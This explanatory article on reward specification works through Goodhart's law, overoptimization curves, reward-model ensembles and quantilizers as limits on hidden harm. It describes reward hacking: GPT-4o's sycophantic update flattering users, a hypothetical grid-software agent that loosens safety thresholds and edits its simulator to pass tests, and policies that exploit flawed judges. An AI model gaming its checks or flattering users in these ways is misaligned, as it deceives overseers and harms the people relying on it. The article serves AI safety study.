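# Using better reward specifications to reduce risk instead of optimizing harder

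## Proxy rewards, optimization strength and the choice a better reward creates

In reward specification, developers turn what they want from an AI system into a score that a computer can calculate. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. No score captures everything its designers want, and hard enough training on a flawed score produces behaviour that earns points without doing what they meant. Developers can respond by improving the score or by training less hard on it. A better score makes harder training tolerable, so developers who improve the score also have to decide whether to use the improvement for better performance or for lower risk.

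### Rewards and optimization

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether to quit a steady job and open a café. The developers want an answer that is accurate and leaves the user better off. This is the true reward, which is what the developers actually want and usually cannot measure in full. In this case, they would have to follow the café for several years. They can measure whether people like the answer. That is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in that training or selection can optimize.

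For chat assistants, the proxy is usually the score of a reward model, which developers train on human or machine judgements so that it can score answers nobody has judged. In the standard recipe, annotators compare two answers, A and B, and pick the better one. The developers then fit the scores so that the probability of preferring A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88%. For code and mathematics, the proxy can instead be a set of tests or an answer key. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such checks cover only the final answer, not how the model reached it, so a fabricated argument can earn the same score as a valid proof.

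A policy is the rule that gives each possible output its probability for a given input. The reference policy is the system's behaviour before optimization. For the café question, it is the distribution of answers the assistant might have given. The simplest optimization method is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, while reinforcement learning updates it step by step so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

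Optimization strength is how hard either method pushes behaviour toward a high proxy reward. One can count samples or training steps, but the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy π has moved from the reference policy π₀:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the question and y runs over the possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a divergence of zero means the distribution of answers has not changed. For best-of-n, the divergence is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula is very nearly exact when the model has very many possible answers and no two receive the same reward, and otherwise it overstates the divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give about 6 nats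 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats.

KL divergence is a rough measure of optimization strength. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to get the same effect, and they warn against using it to compare methods. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

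### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a pattern seen in past statistics tends to break down once people use it to control events. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

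*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, occurs when the proxy equals the true reward plus random error, so choosing the top score partly means choosing a lucky error. When both parts follow a normal distribution, an answer that scores one point above average has a true reward that is, on average, only Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)) points above average. With equal variances, that is half a point. Reducing the error variance to a third raises it to three quarters. This is disappointing but not dangerous, because the true reward keeps rising as long as the proxy does.

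Extremal Goodhart is worse because selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary answers to the café question, warmer answers may also tend to be more thoughtful, so the reward model gives points for warmth. With enough optimization, the top-scoring answer tells the user that the plan is visionary and that they should resign on Monday. Gao and colleagues give answer length as another example, and attribute the declines in true quality that they measured mainly to extremal Goodhart.

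In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent manipulates the measure for its own ends. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 study were too weak to use adversarial strategies, so they advised caution in extrapolating from them.

Overoptimization is optimization past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward still rises. It is easy to confuse with overfitting. Lambert distinguishes the two in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does get better at earning the score, even on new questions, but the score is a flawed measure of the true reward.

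Something similar to the café answer happened in a deployed model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The episode is only indirect evidence about optimization strength, because the reward itself changed and nobody published a curve of results against optimization strength. It still shows how a developer can add information to a reward, reasonably expect an improvement, and get a worse proxy.

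### Three uses of an improvement

Suppose the assistant's developers really do improve their reward model. They pay experienced advisers to judge the career answers, say, and the new model stops giving points for flattery. They can now do one of three things:

- raise optimization strength until the expected failure is back where it was, which turns the whole improvement into performance;
- hold strength fixed, which gives somewhat better answers and also leaves more room before the turning point;
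- lower strength until the quality of the answers is back where it was, which takes the whole improvement as safety.

In an invented example, the assistant uses best-of-16, and the better reward model moves the turning point from 6 nats to 9. Quality follows √K − K/(2√K*), where K is the KL divergence in use and K* its value at the turning point. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of this shape to best-of-n.

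| | n | KL (nats) | Turning point (nats) | Turning point ÷ KL | Quality | Ceiling on hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 16 | 1.8 | 6 | 3.3 | 0.98 | 16 × C |
| New, strength raised | 41 | 2.7 | 9 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 41 × C |
| New, strength held | 16 | 1.8 | 9 | 4.9 | 1.05 | 16 × C |
| New, strength lowered | 12 | 1.6 | 9 | 5.7 | 0.99 | 12 × C |

Keeping optimization strength fixed gains a little under a third of the quality that raising it would have brought. Whether the rest is wasted depends on what the developer values. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how large a KL budget, meaning an upper limit on the KL divergence, a given amount of preference data can support. It finds that the budget should grow like log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons in the data and p is the share of all possible answers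 that are relevant to a given prompt. A hundredfold increase in data then supports about 4.6 more nats. The developer risks overoptimization if the budget grows faster than this and misses out on improvement if it grows more slowly. But the paper's model values only the average true reward, so it cannot count any benefit from deliberately leaving some improvement unused.

### Two meanings of safety margin

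The table has two columns about safety because "safety margin" can mean two things, and they do not move together.

A safety margin can mean the gap between the optimization strength in use and the turning point. Engineers work with a similar quantity, the factor of safety, which is the load a structure can bear divided by the load it has to carry. The column of ratios uses the same calculation. The habit of staying well below the estimated point of failure, because the estimate may be off, carries over to optimization, but not much else does. Optimization concentrates on exactly those outputs that the proxy overrates, whereas traffic on a bridge does not target its weakest bolt. Engineers can also load a beam until it breaks, but developers cannot observe the true reward, so they have to locate the turning point with another proxy. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of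 human judges. A ratio calculated for best-of-n also cannot be applied to reinforcement learning, which uses KL so differently.

A safety margin can also mean a lower ceiling on hidden loss, the harm that the proxy reward does not count. In the café case this might be the savings of people who took bad advice and had liked it at the time. Say that answers from the reference policy cause C units of such harm on average. Best-of-n can make no answer more than n times as probable as it was before, so the expected hidden loss cannot exceed n × C, however perversely the proxy and the harm happen to line up. (Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best, rest on the same reasoning.)

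That ceiling does not depend directly on the proxy's accuracy. Developers who go from 16 samples to 41 stay at the same ratio to the turning point, but the worst case for hidden loss grows more than two and a half times. The ceiling stays the same if they hold strength fixed and falls if they lower it. The exception is an improvement that counts a harm the old proxy left out, which shrinks C and so lowers the ceiling even at fixed strength.

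The distance from the turning point is more useful for tracking gradual decay in answer quality, while the ceiling is more useful for rare and severe harm. But the ceiling is reassuring only if C is very small, and C is hard to estimate because the harm is hidden.

### Where the idea of holding back came from

Limiting optimization as a deliberate safety measure goes back to 2015, when Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. A year later, in MIRI's *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) made "mild optimization" one of eight research topics and described it as designing systems that pursue their goals "without trying too hard". They illustrated the problem with a system that is told to make 1,000 paperclips and spends every resource it can get on making certain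 that there really are 1,000. They noted that many AI systems of the day were mild optimizers only because they were weak. They also found the practice already in use in early stopping, which ends training before the system fits its data too closely, and in computer games whose designers limit how far ahead the machine player may search.

Telling a system to settle for a good enough result does not by itself make it optimize mildly, because this sets a minimum result without limiting effort. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Mild optimization* uses the example of painting one car pink. A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success also accepts an extreme plan with a 99.999999% chance.

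Taylor and colleagues divided alignment research into value specification, which makes objectives more accurate, and error tolerance, which keeps systems safe when objectives are inaccurate. A developer who improves a reward and then declines to optimize harder is using progress in value specification to increase error tolerance. According to Arbital, mild optimization should reduce how much a system's safety depends on its other parts, but designers should still build those parts as if there were no other safeguard.

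### Outputs that evaluators have not been tested on

Developers can't simply measure how accurate their reward is and optimize up to the matching limit, because they measure accuracy on outputs they already have. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this as a problem of two distributions. Developers train and test the reward model on one set of prompts and answers, but the optimized policy produces another, including answers that were rare or absent in the first. Accurate predictions on the first set don't guarantee accurate predictions on the second. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point more loosely: typical outputs are safe from extremal Goodhart, but optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. Optimizing harder after improving the reward therefore moves the system away from the outputs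 on which developers established the improvement.

Human evaluators also miss problems. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small-scale trial liked the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive evaluation and trial results.

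A reward can remain reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) against a judge designed to report how sure it was, and compared the judge's scores with an answer key across all 25,600 samples in each run. The judge stayed accurate as the answers changed, and its average score never rose above the model's true accuracy. This is good evidence that a better reward can withstand some optimization, but the questions had known answers, which left little room for hidden loss. The trained model also benefited only partly, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, the answers were all right or all wrong, so the reward gave the model almost nothing to learn from.

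*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing safety simulations. A very capable agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which cuts the outage count, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers can patch any one such failure once they have seen it, but they cannot list them all in advance. The paper also proves a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy carries about the true reward, some choice of proxy and some limited optimization pressure will do better than not optimizing at all, provided that the available starting policies differ in how well they turn out. The proof shows that such a pressure exists but gives no way to find it for a particular system.

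## What a better reward model buys at a fixed level of optimization

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how much optimization particular reward models could take and how this changed as the models improved. Many later studies of overoptimization copy their set-up. Their curves also let us roughly estimate the effects of raising optimization strength compared with leaving it unchanged.

### The gold-model experiment

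Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked its gold score, with the reference policy's score set at zero.

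The gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL as the measure of distance from the reference policy, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to known points. The reinforcement-learning formula is less certain, because its slope is infinite at zero and so it must be wrong for very small changes.

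Under both methods, β fell roughly logarithmically as the proxy's parameter count grew. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so a bigger reward model mainly delayed and softened the decline. Gao and colleagues interpret the results to mean that regressional Goodhart lowers α, while extremal Goodhart mostly affects β.

More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients changed less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times over the same comparisons made no difference.

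The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If this holds beyond the two sizes tested, developers could keep the same KL cap when they upgrade the policy.

In one published example, the gold model itself makes a mistake. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", best-of-100 returned a tornado, and best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, with a description of the damage it does to passing vehicles. The gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge (0.55 against 0.48). The curves don't show mistakes that the proxy and gold models share, so the turning point could come earlier with real people.

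### Raising, holding or lowering strength after an improvement

The numbers here are illustrative; only the shape of the curve comes from the experiment. A developer using best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2 has found that true reward peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples). A new reward model then appears to halve β. The last column shows the results if β is actually still 0.2.

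| | d | KL (nats) | n | True reward if β = 0.1 | True reward if β is still 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength raised to the new peak | 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 2.5 | 0 |
| Strength held | 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.875 | 1.25 |
| Strength lowered | 1.46 | 2.1 | about 22 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

The developer who holds strength fixed still gets half of the available gain. The new reward model makes fewer of the errors that best-of-1,400 was exploiting, so the same amount of selection finds better answers. On this curve, the gain at fixed strength equals the reduction in β multiplied by the current KL divergence, or 0.1 × 6.25 = 0.625. The café assistant gained less at fixed strength because it was using only 1.8 nats, and there was little overoptimization to remove.

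The share of the available gain that a developer gets by staying at the old peak depends on how much β falls. If the new model cut β to a third of its old value, that share would be a third, and even a proxy with β = 0 could only double the old reward at that point. Raising α from 1 to 1.2 and leaving β alone moves the peak only from d = 2.5 to d = 3, so a developer who stays at the old peak gets 91% of the gain. Under a fixed cap, a reward model that is less noisy on ordinary answers therefore gives almost its full benefit, while one that is more robust on extreme answers helps most when developers optimize further.

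Nobody can draw 200 billion samples for each question, so a developer who wanted the whole gain would have to switch to reinforcement learning, where both the possible gain and the possible loss are larger. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7 and the true reward is 1.36. Halving β moves the peak to d = 20, where the true reward is 5.0. Staying at d = 2.7 yields 2.0, which is less than a fifth of the gain. If the reward model has not actually improved and β is still 0.5, the true reward at d = 20 is −10. This figure shows how fast the loss from a mistake can grow, but it is not a forecast, because d = 20 means about 400 nats and a fitted formula need not hold that far out.

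In the best-of-n example, if the developer misjudged the reward model, moving to the new peak loses the whole gain in true reward, while staying at the old peak leaves it unchanged. Someone who cared only about average true reward and was choosing between these two options should move only if they were more than two-thirds sure that β had really halved. (They could also move part of the way, which bears on whether a cap should rise as the reward improves.) This calculation ignores hidden loss. The ceiling on that loss, n × C, is too high at 200 billion samples to offer any protection. Lowering strength from the old peak to 22 samples cuts the ceiling more than sixtyfold.

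Halving β is also a very large improvement. In Aouad and colleagues' proposed scaling law, the best attainable gain grows with the square root of log(pM). Doubling that gain, as the example does, requires raising pM to the fourth power, say from 100 relevant comparisons to 100 million. The predicted dependence on data fitted well throughout their tests, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

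Their law also implies that, under a fixed KL budget, extra data stops helping once log(pM) exceeds that budget. At 6.25 nats, that happens after roughly 500 relevant comparisons. But the experiments chose the best n separately for each proxy, so they support the slow growth with data but provide little evidence about this plateau.

### Mistaking a better test score for a better reward

A developer can wrongly conclude that a reward model has improved because the usual evidence is accuracy on held-out comparisons, which can rise without the model becoming any safer to optimize.

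Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three options, the first with a true reward of 1 and the other two with 0. The data compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Because judgements are noisy, the third option has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, standard training pushes its score up without limit, because no other comparison contradicts the result, and a policy that optimizes hard will always choose it. The reward model would still score very well on a test set drawn in the same proportions, which would hardly ever include the faulty comparison. Zhu and colleagues fix this by gradually replacing the recorded winners with the model's own probabilities, which keeps rare comparisons from having so much effect.

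The same thing can happen when the proxy's errors are among its highest-scoring answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built a proxy that matched the true reward exactly on 95% of 60,000 answers and was inversely related to it on the top 5%. With 50 samples, there is a 92% chance of drawing at least one answer from that top 5%, and best-of-n will then pick one of them. From about 50 samples onward, a rule that chose among the samples at random but favoured high scores did about 10% better than best-of-n.

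Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give more direct evidence in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used the judges' preferences to train other models to write stories. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. At every size tested, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges trained the better writers. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. But the pattern also appeared within a single training run, where a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

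A more accurate reward model can produce a worse result when training always stops at the same step. In one comparison, training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60% to 83% accuracy. The writing model trained on the improved judge peaked at 803 points on an Elo scale (the kind of rating used in chess) but fell to 501 by step 460, when the model trained on the unimproved judge was at 542. A fixed limit on optimization preserves the gain from a better judge only if performance doesn't start falling earlier in training than it did with the old judge.

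Judge size was a better guide. With a 4-billion-parameter writer, replacing a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719, after almost the same number of training steps. This is close to the prediction in the worked example for a developer who doesn't optimize harder. The size of the actual improvement in the stories is less certain. In the run with the 4-billion-parameter judge, 94% of the writer's stories at its peak had the same opening line, and the gold evaluator evidently didn't penalize this. When a different judge model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it favoured the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is not distinguishable from chance.

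### Using several reward models at once

A developer can improve a proxy without more data or a larger model by training several reward models and combining their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a reward model on the same data, with different random starting points and orderings. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

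- taking the mean;
- taking the lowest score, so that an answer has to satisfy every copy;
- taking the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance between the copies.

The reasoning is that the copies should agree on familiar answers and disagree on strange ones, so disagreement shows where the proxy is likely to be wrong. The researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the preference labels flipped to imitate human inconsistency.

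In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples (about 8.4 nats), ensembles that used the lowest score or penalized variance showed no overoptimization, even with noisy labels (some of them flipped). Ensembles that used the mean score still overoptimized when labels were noisy, since one model that badly overrates an answer can pull the average up. With optimization fixed at 12,500 samples, all the ensembles beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Much of the 75% gain came from avoiding a decline that the single models had already suffered.

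Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two conservative ensembles reduced it, but eliminated it only with a small KL divergence penalty, which Gao and colleagues had found to act much like early stopping. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, and it lost a good deal of performance. Ensembles also added to the gains from larger reward models and more data, and four or five models per ensemble were enough.

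Reward models in an ensemble can share blind spots if they start from the same pretrained model and see the same data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used preferences from human annotators, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, and several real hacks got past them. The study included ensembles whose members differed in pretraining as well as ones that differed only in fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the judgements of an ensemble of evaluators and checked its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed later in training while the ensemble's reward kept rising, much as it had with a single evaluator. An ensemble can allow much more optimization before performance starts to fall, but a developer who removes the cap on optimization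 because an ensemble is in place is relying on the evaluators having different weaknesses.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on answers from the current policy, so that its training data includes the kind of output it now scores. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add βd log k to the true reward if the coefficients stay constant. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining with a gold model and found that overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

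### When true reward never falls, or falls at once

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured is common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. But it is not inevitable. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it never does harm.

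Khalaf and colleagues list four ways true reward can change as methods such as best-of-n optimize harder: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They present a theorem that true reward never changes direction more than once, which would make the best optimization strength easy to find. The theorem is too broad as stated. For example, if the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others, best-of-3 averages 0.61, best-of-45 averages 0.05 and best-of-10,000 comes very close to 1, so true reward changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank increases. That may often be true of a reward model that fails only at the top of its range, but a developer can't assume it.

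Changing the selection rule can also remove the decline. On GSM8K, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while a version designed to be pessimistic about unfamiliar answers kept improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reached a similar result in theory: ordinary best-of-n is as good as any method at producing answers that win comparisons when n is chosen well, and a regularized version keeps improving as n grows. With such a rule, adding samples does not keep increasing the strength of optimization, because the rule keeps the output close to the reference policy.

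The turning point can also depend on the size of the policy, although Gao and colleagues did not find this with the two sizes they compared. When Raychev and colleagues trained writing policies of several sizes against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. The two results may be compatible, because Raychev and colleagues counted steps and Gao and colleagues compared KL divergence. If a developer caps the number of steps, a larger policy could still pass the turning point with the same cap and reward.

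A cap on optimization helps least when true reward starts falling almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at training step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. At step 45 the KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats. Over the full 476 steps, answers grew by an average of 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon, while accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions dropped by 43 percentage points. A budget measured in whole nats would not have prevented any of this. The earliest checkpoint measured was the best, so fixing the problem required a different reward.

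## Choosing at random from the best options: quantilizers

Developers can use Jessica Taylor's quantilizer to limit hidden loss even if they can't locate the turning point and don't know where the proxy goes wrong.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each option the probability it would have in ordinary behaviour. Taylor had human actions in mind, but for a chat assistant the base distribution can be the reference policy. The quantilizer ranks the options by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

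Suppose the reference policy tells the would-be café owner to resign at once in 10% of its answers, suggests a trial run at weekends in 40%, and advises against the plan in 50%. The reward model ranks the three answers in that order, from best to worst. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer recommends resigning 20% of the time and a trial run 80% of the time. With q = 0.2, it gives each of these answers half the time. At q = 0.1 it always tells the user to resign, as a maximizer would, and at q = 1 it imitates the reference policy. A quantilizer therefore does little to prevent a bad answer that is already common in the reference policy.

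### The ceiling on hidden loss

Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and rescaling it divides each surviving probability by q, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(y) be the hidden loss from option y, and assume it is never negative. With π₀ for the base distribution and π_q for the quantilizer,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\pi_0(y)}{q}\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

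The proxy reward appears nowhere in this inequality.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee earns more proxy reward. A rule that keeps expected hidden loss within 1/q times its base level, whatever the loss turns out to be, can't make any option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because all of the loss might come from that option. The quantilizer earns the most proxy reward within this limit by raising the probability of the best option as far as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The result assumes that the developer has no information about which options cause the harm. A developer who knows that a particular option is harmful can do better by banning it.

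### Keeping or spending a better specification

Ryan Carey's "robust reward problem" puts proxy reward and hidden loss in the same units. An option's true reward is its proxy reward minus its hidden loss, and ordinary behaviour has an expected hidden loss of at most k (the C of the café example). The aim is to guarantee as much true reward as possible. A quantilizer guarantees

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[\text{proxy reward}] - \frac{k}{q}$$

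With k = 0.02 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 0.2. If the developers improve the specification so that it counts half of the harm it used to miss, k falls to 0.01. The table assumes that the proxy scores of ordinary outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 before and after the change, so the top fraction q scores 1 − q/2 on average.

| | k | q | Bound on hidden loss | Expected proxy reward | Guaranteed true reward |
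|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old specification | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| New, q held | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| New, q halved | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.975 | 0.775 |

Keeping q the same halves the bound. Halving q restores the old bound, which gives up 0.1 of guaranteed safety for only 0.025 more proxy reward. The gain is this small because the best outputs here score barely higher than the merely good ones. If the scores instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, halving q adds about 0.3 of proxy reward, and the guaranteed true reward goes up.

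Lowering q raises the guarantee as long as q times the gap between the average and lowest scores among the options kept is more than k. In the table, that product is 0.005 at q = 0.1, which is below both values of k. So these developers were filtering too hard even before the improvement, and would get a better guarantee by raising q.

Carey was not very optimistic that quantilizing would often help. Even a little optimization can weaken the worst-case bound a lot, usually by more than it increases proxy reward, so plain imitation often gives the better guarantee. Quantilizing is most useful when some options are fairly common in ordinary behaviour and also much better than average. The bound provides no extra protection if no single output could do as much harm as k/q, because then even a maximizer stays within it.

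Testing can bound k only for harms that testers can recognize, and only down to a certain frequency. If 10,000 outputs from the base distribution contain no serious harm, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of outputs cause it. This limit rises to 0.3% for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and to 30% with q = 0.001.

### Best-of-n obeys the same kind of bound

Quantilizers are mostly a theoretical device, while best-of-n is, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, one of the most widely used ways of aligning a model's output without retraining it. The n × C ceiling in the café example is its version of the guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each output. Let F be the chance that one draw from the reference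 policy scores no higher than output y, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y if all n draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower. If no two outputs have the same score, the probability of this is

$$F^n - G^n = (F - G)\,(F^{n-1} + F^{n-2}G + \dots + G^{n-1}) \;\le\; n\,(F - G) = n\,\pi_0(y)$$

The second bracket contains n terms, none larger than 1, which gives the inequality and, with it, the ceiling.

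For the same worst case, though, best-of-n selects less effectively than a quantilizer. According to Beirami and colleagues, the output of best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, so it needs 19 samples to reach 95%, which makes its worst case 19 times the base level. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 also reaches 95%, but its worst case is 10 times the base level.

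It is easy to build an approximate quantilizer from the same parts by drawing 100 outputs and returning one of the ten best at random. An output must appear among the 100 draws and then be chosen from the top ten, a one-in-ten chance, so it becomes at most ten times as likely as in a single draw. The drawback is that this takes ten times as many draws as best-of-10, which has the same limit.

Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error on outputs from the reference policy, ε², instead of by k. Applied to a quantilizer, their reasoning limits the expected gap between proxy and true reward to √(ε²/q). If the typical error, ε, is 0.1 and q = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.32. Halving ε lets a developer optimize harder by cutting q to a quarter without weakening the bound, whereas halving k in Carey's problem allows q to fall only by half. Jeremy Gillen has proposed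 setting q from a measured limit on the proxy's error. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall of best-of-n does grow roughly as √(nε²), so the danger is not just a product of cautious mathematics.

### An unsafe base distribution

A quantilizer multiplies any hidden loss in its base distribution, so it needs a base distribution we can trust. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model trained on human writing and prompted to describe how a good person would carry out a task. But the model might write as someone who wrongly believes they are good. In less typical outputs, it might write as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

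An imitation of a safe person can also be less safe than the person. Suppose the person would never take some catastrophic action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. If the action has the highest proxy reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it 1% of the time, and one with q = 0.001 takes it every time.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this weakness in systems that use a KL penalty to stay close to an imitator, and recommends using a pessimistic imitator instead. This imitator gives an action substantial probability only when it is confident that the human might take it, and with the remaining probability it asks the human for help. This should help quantilizers for the same reason. The drawback is that a human must keep supervising the system, which may have to ask for help so often in unfamiliar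 situations that it does little by itself.

A very accurate imitator can leave the quantilizer with nothing to choose between. If people nearly always do the same thing in a given situation, the top tenth of the distribution consists of that one thing. Designers could get more variety by changing incidental details, such as the order in which a person sees the options, but some of those changes would make the person's decisions worse.

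### Long sequences of choices

The 1/q ceiling applies to a single choice. Suppose a harm requires three unusual actions in a row, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance under the base distribution. Ordinary behaviour then produces it once in a million attempts. A system that quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.1 can produce it once in a thousand attempts, because the factor of ten applies three times. Over m actions, the ceiling is (1/q)^m. The overall ceiling would be 1/q if the harms of different actions were independent and added up, but a long plan usually succeeds or causes damage because its steps build on one another.

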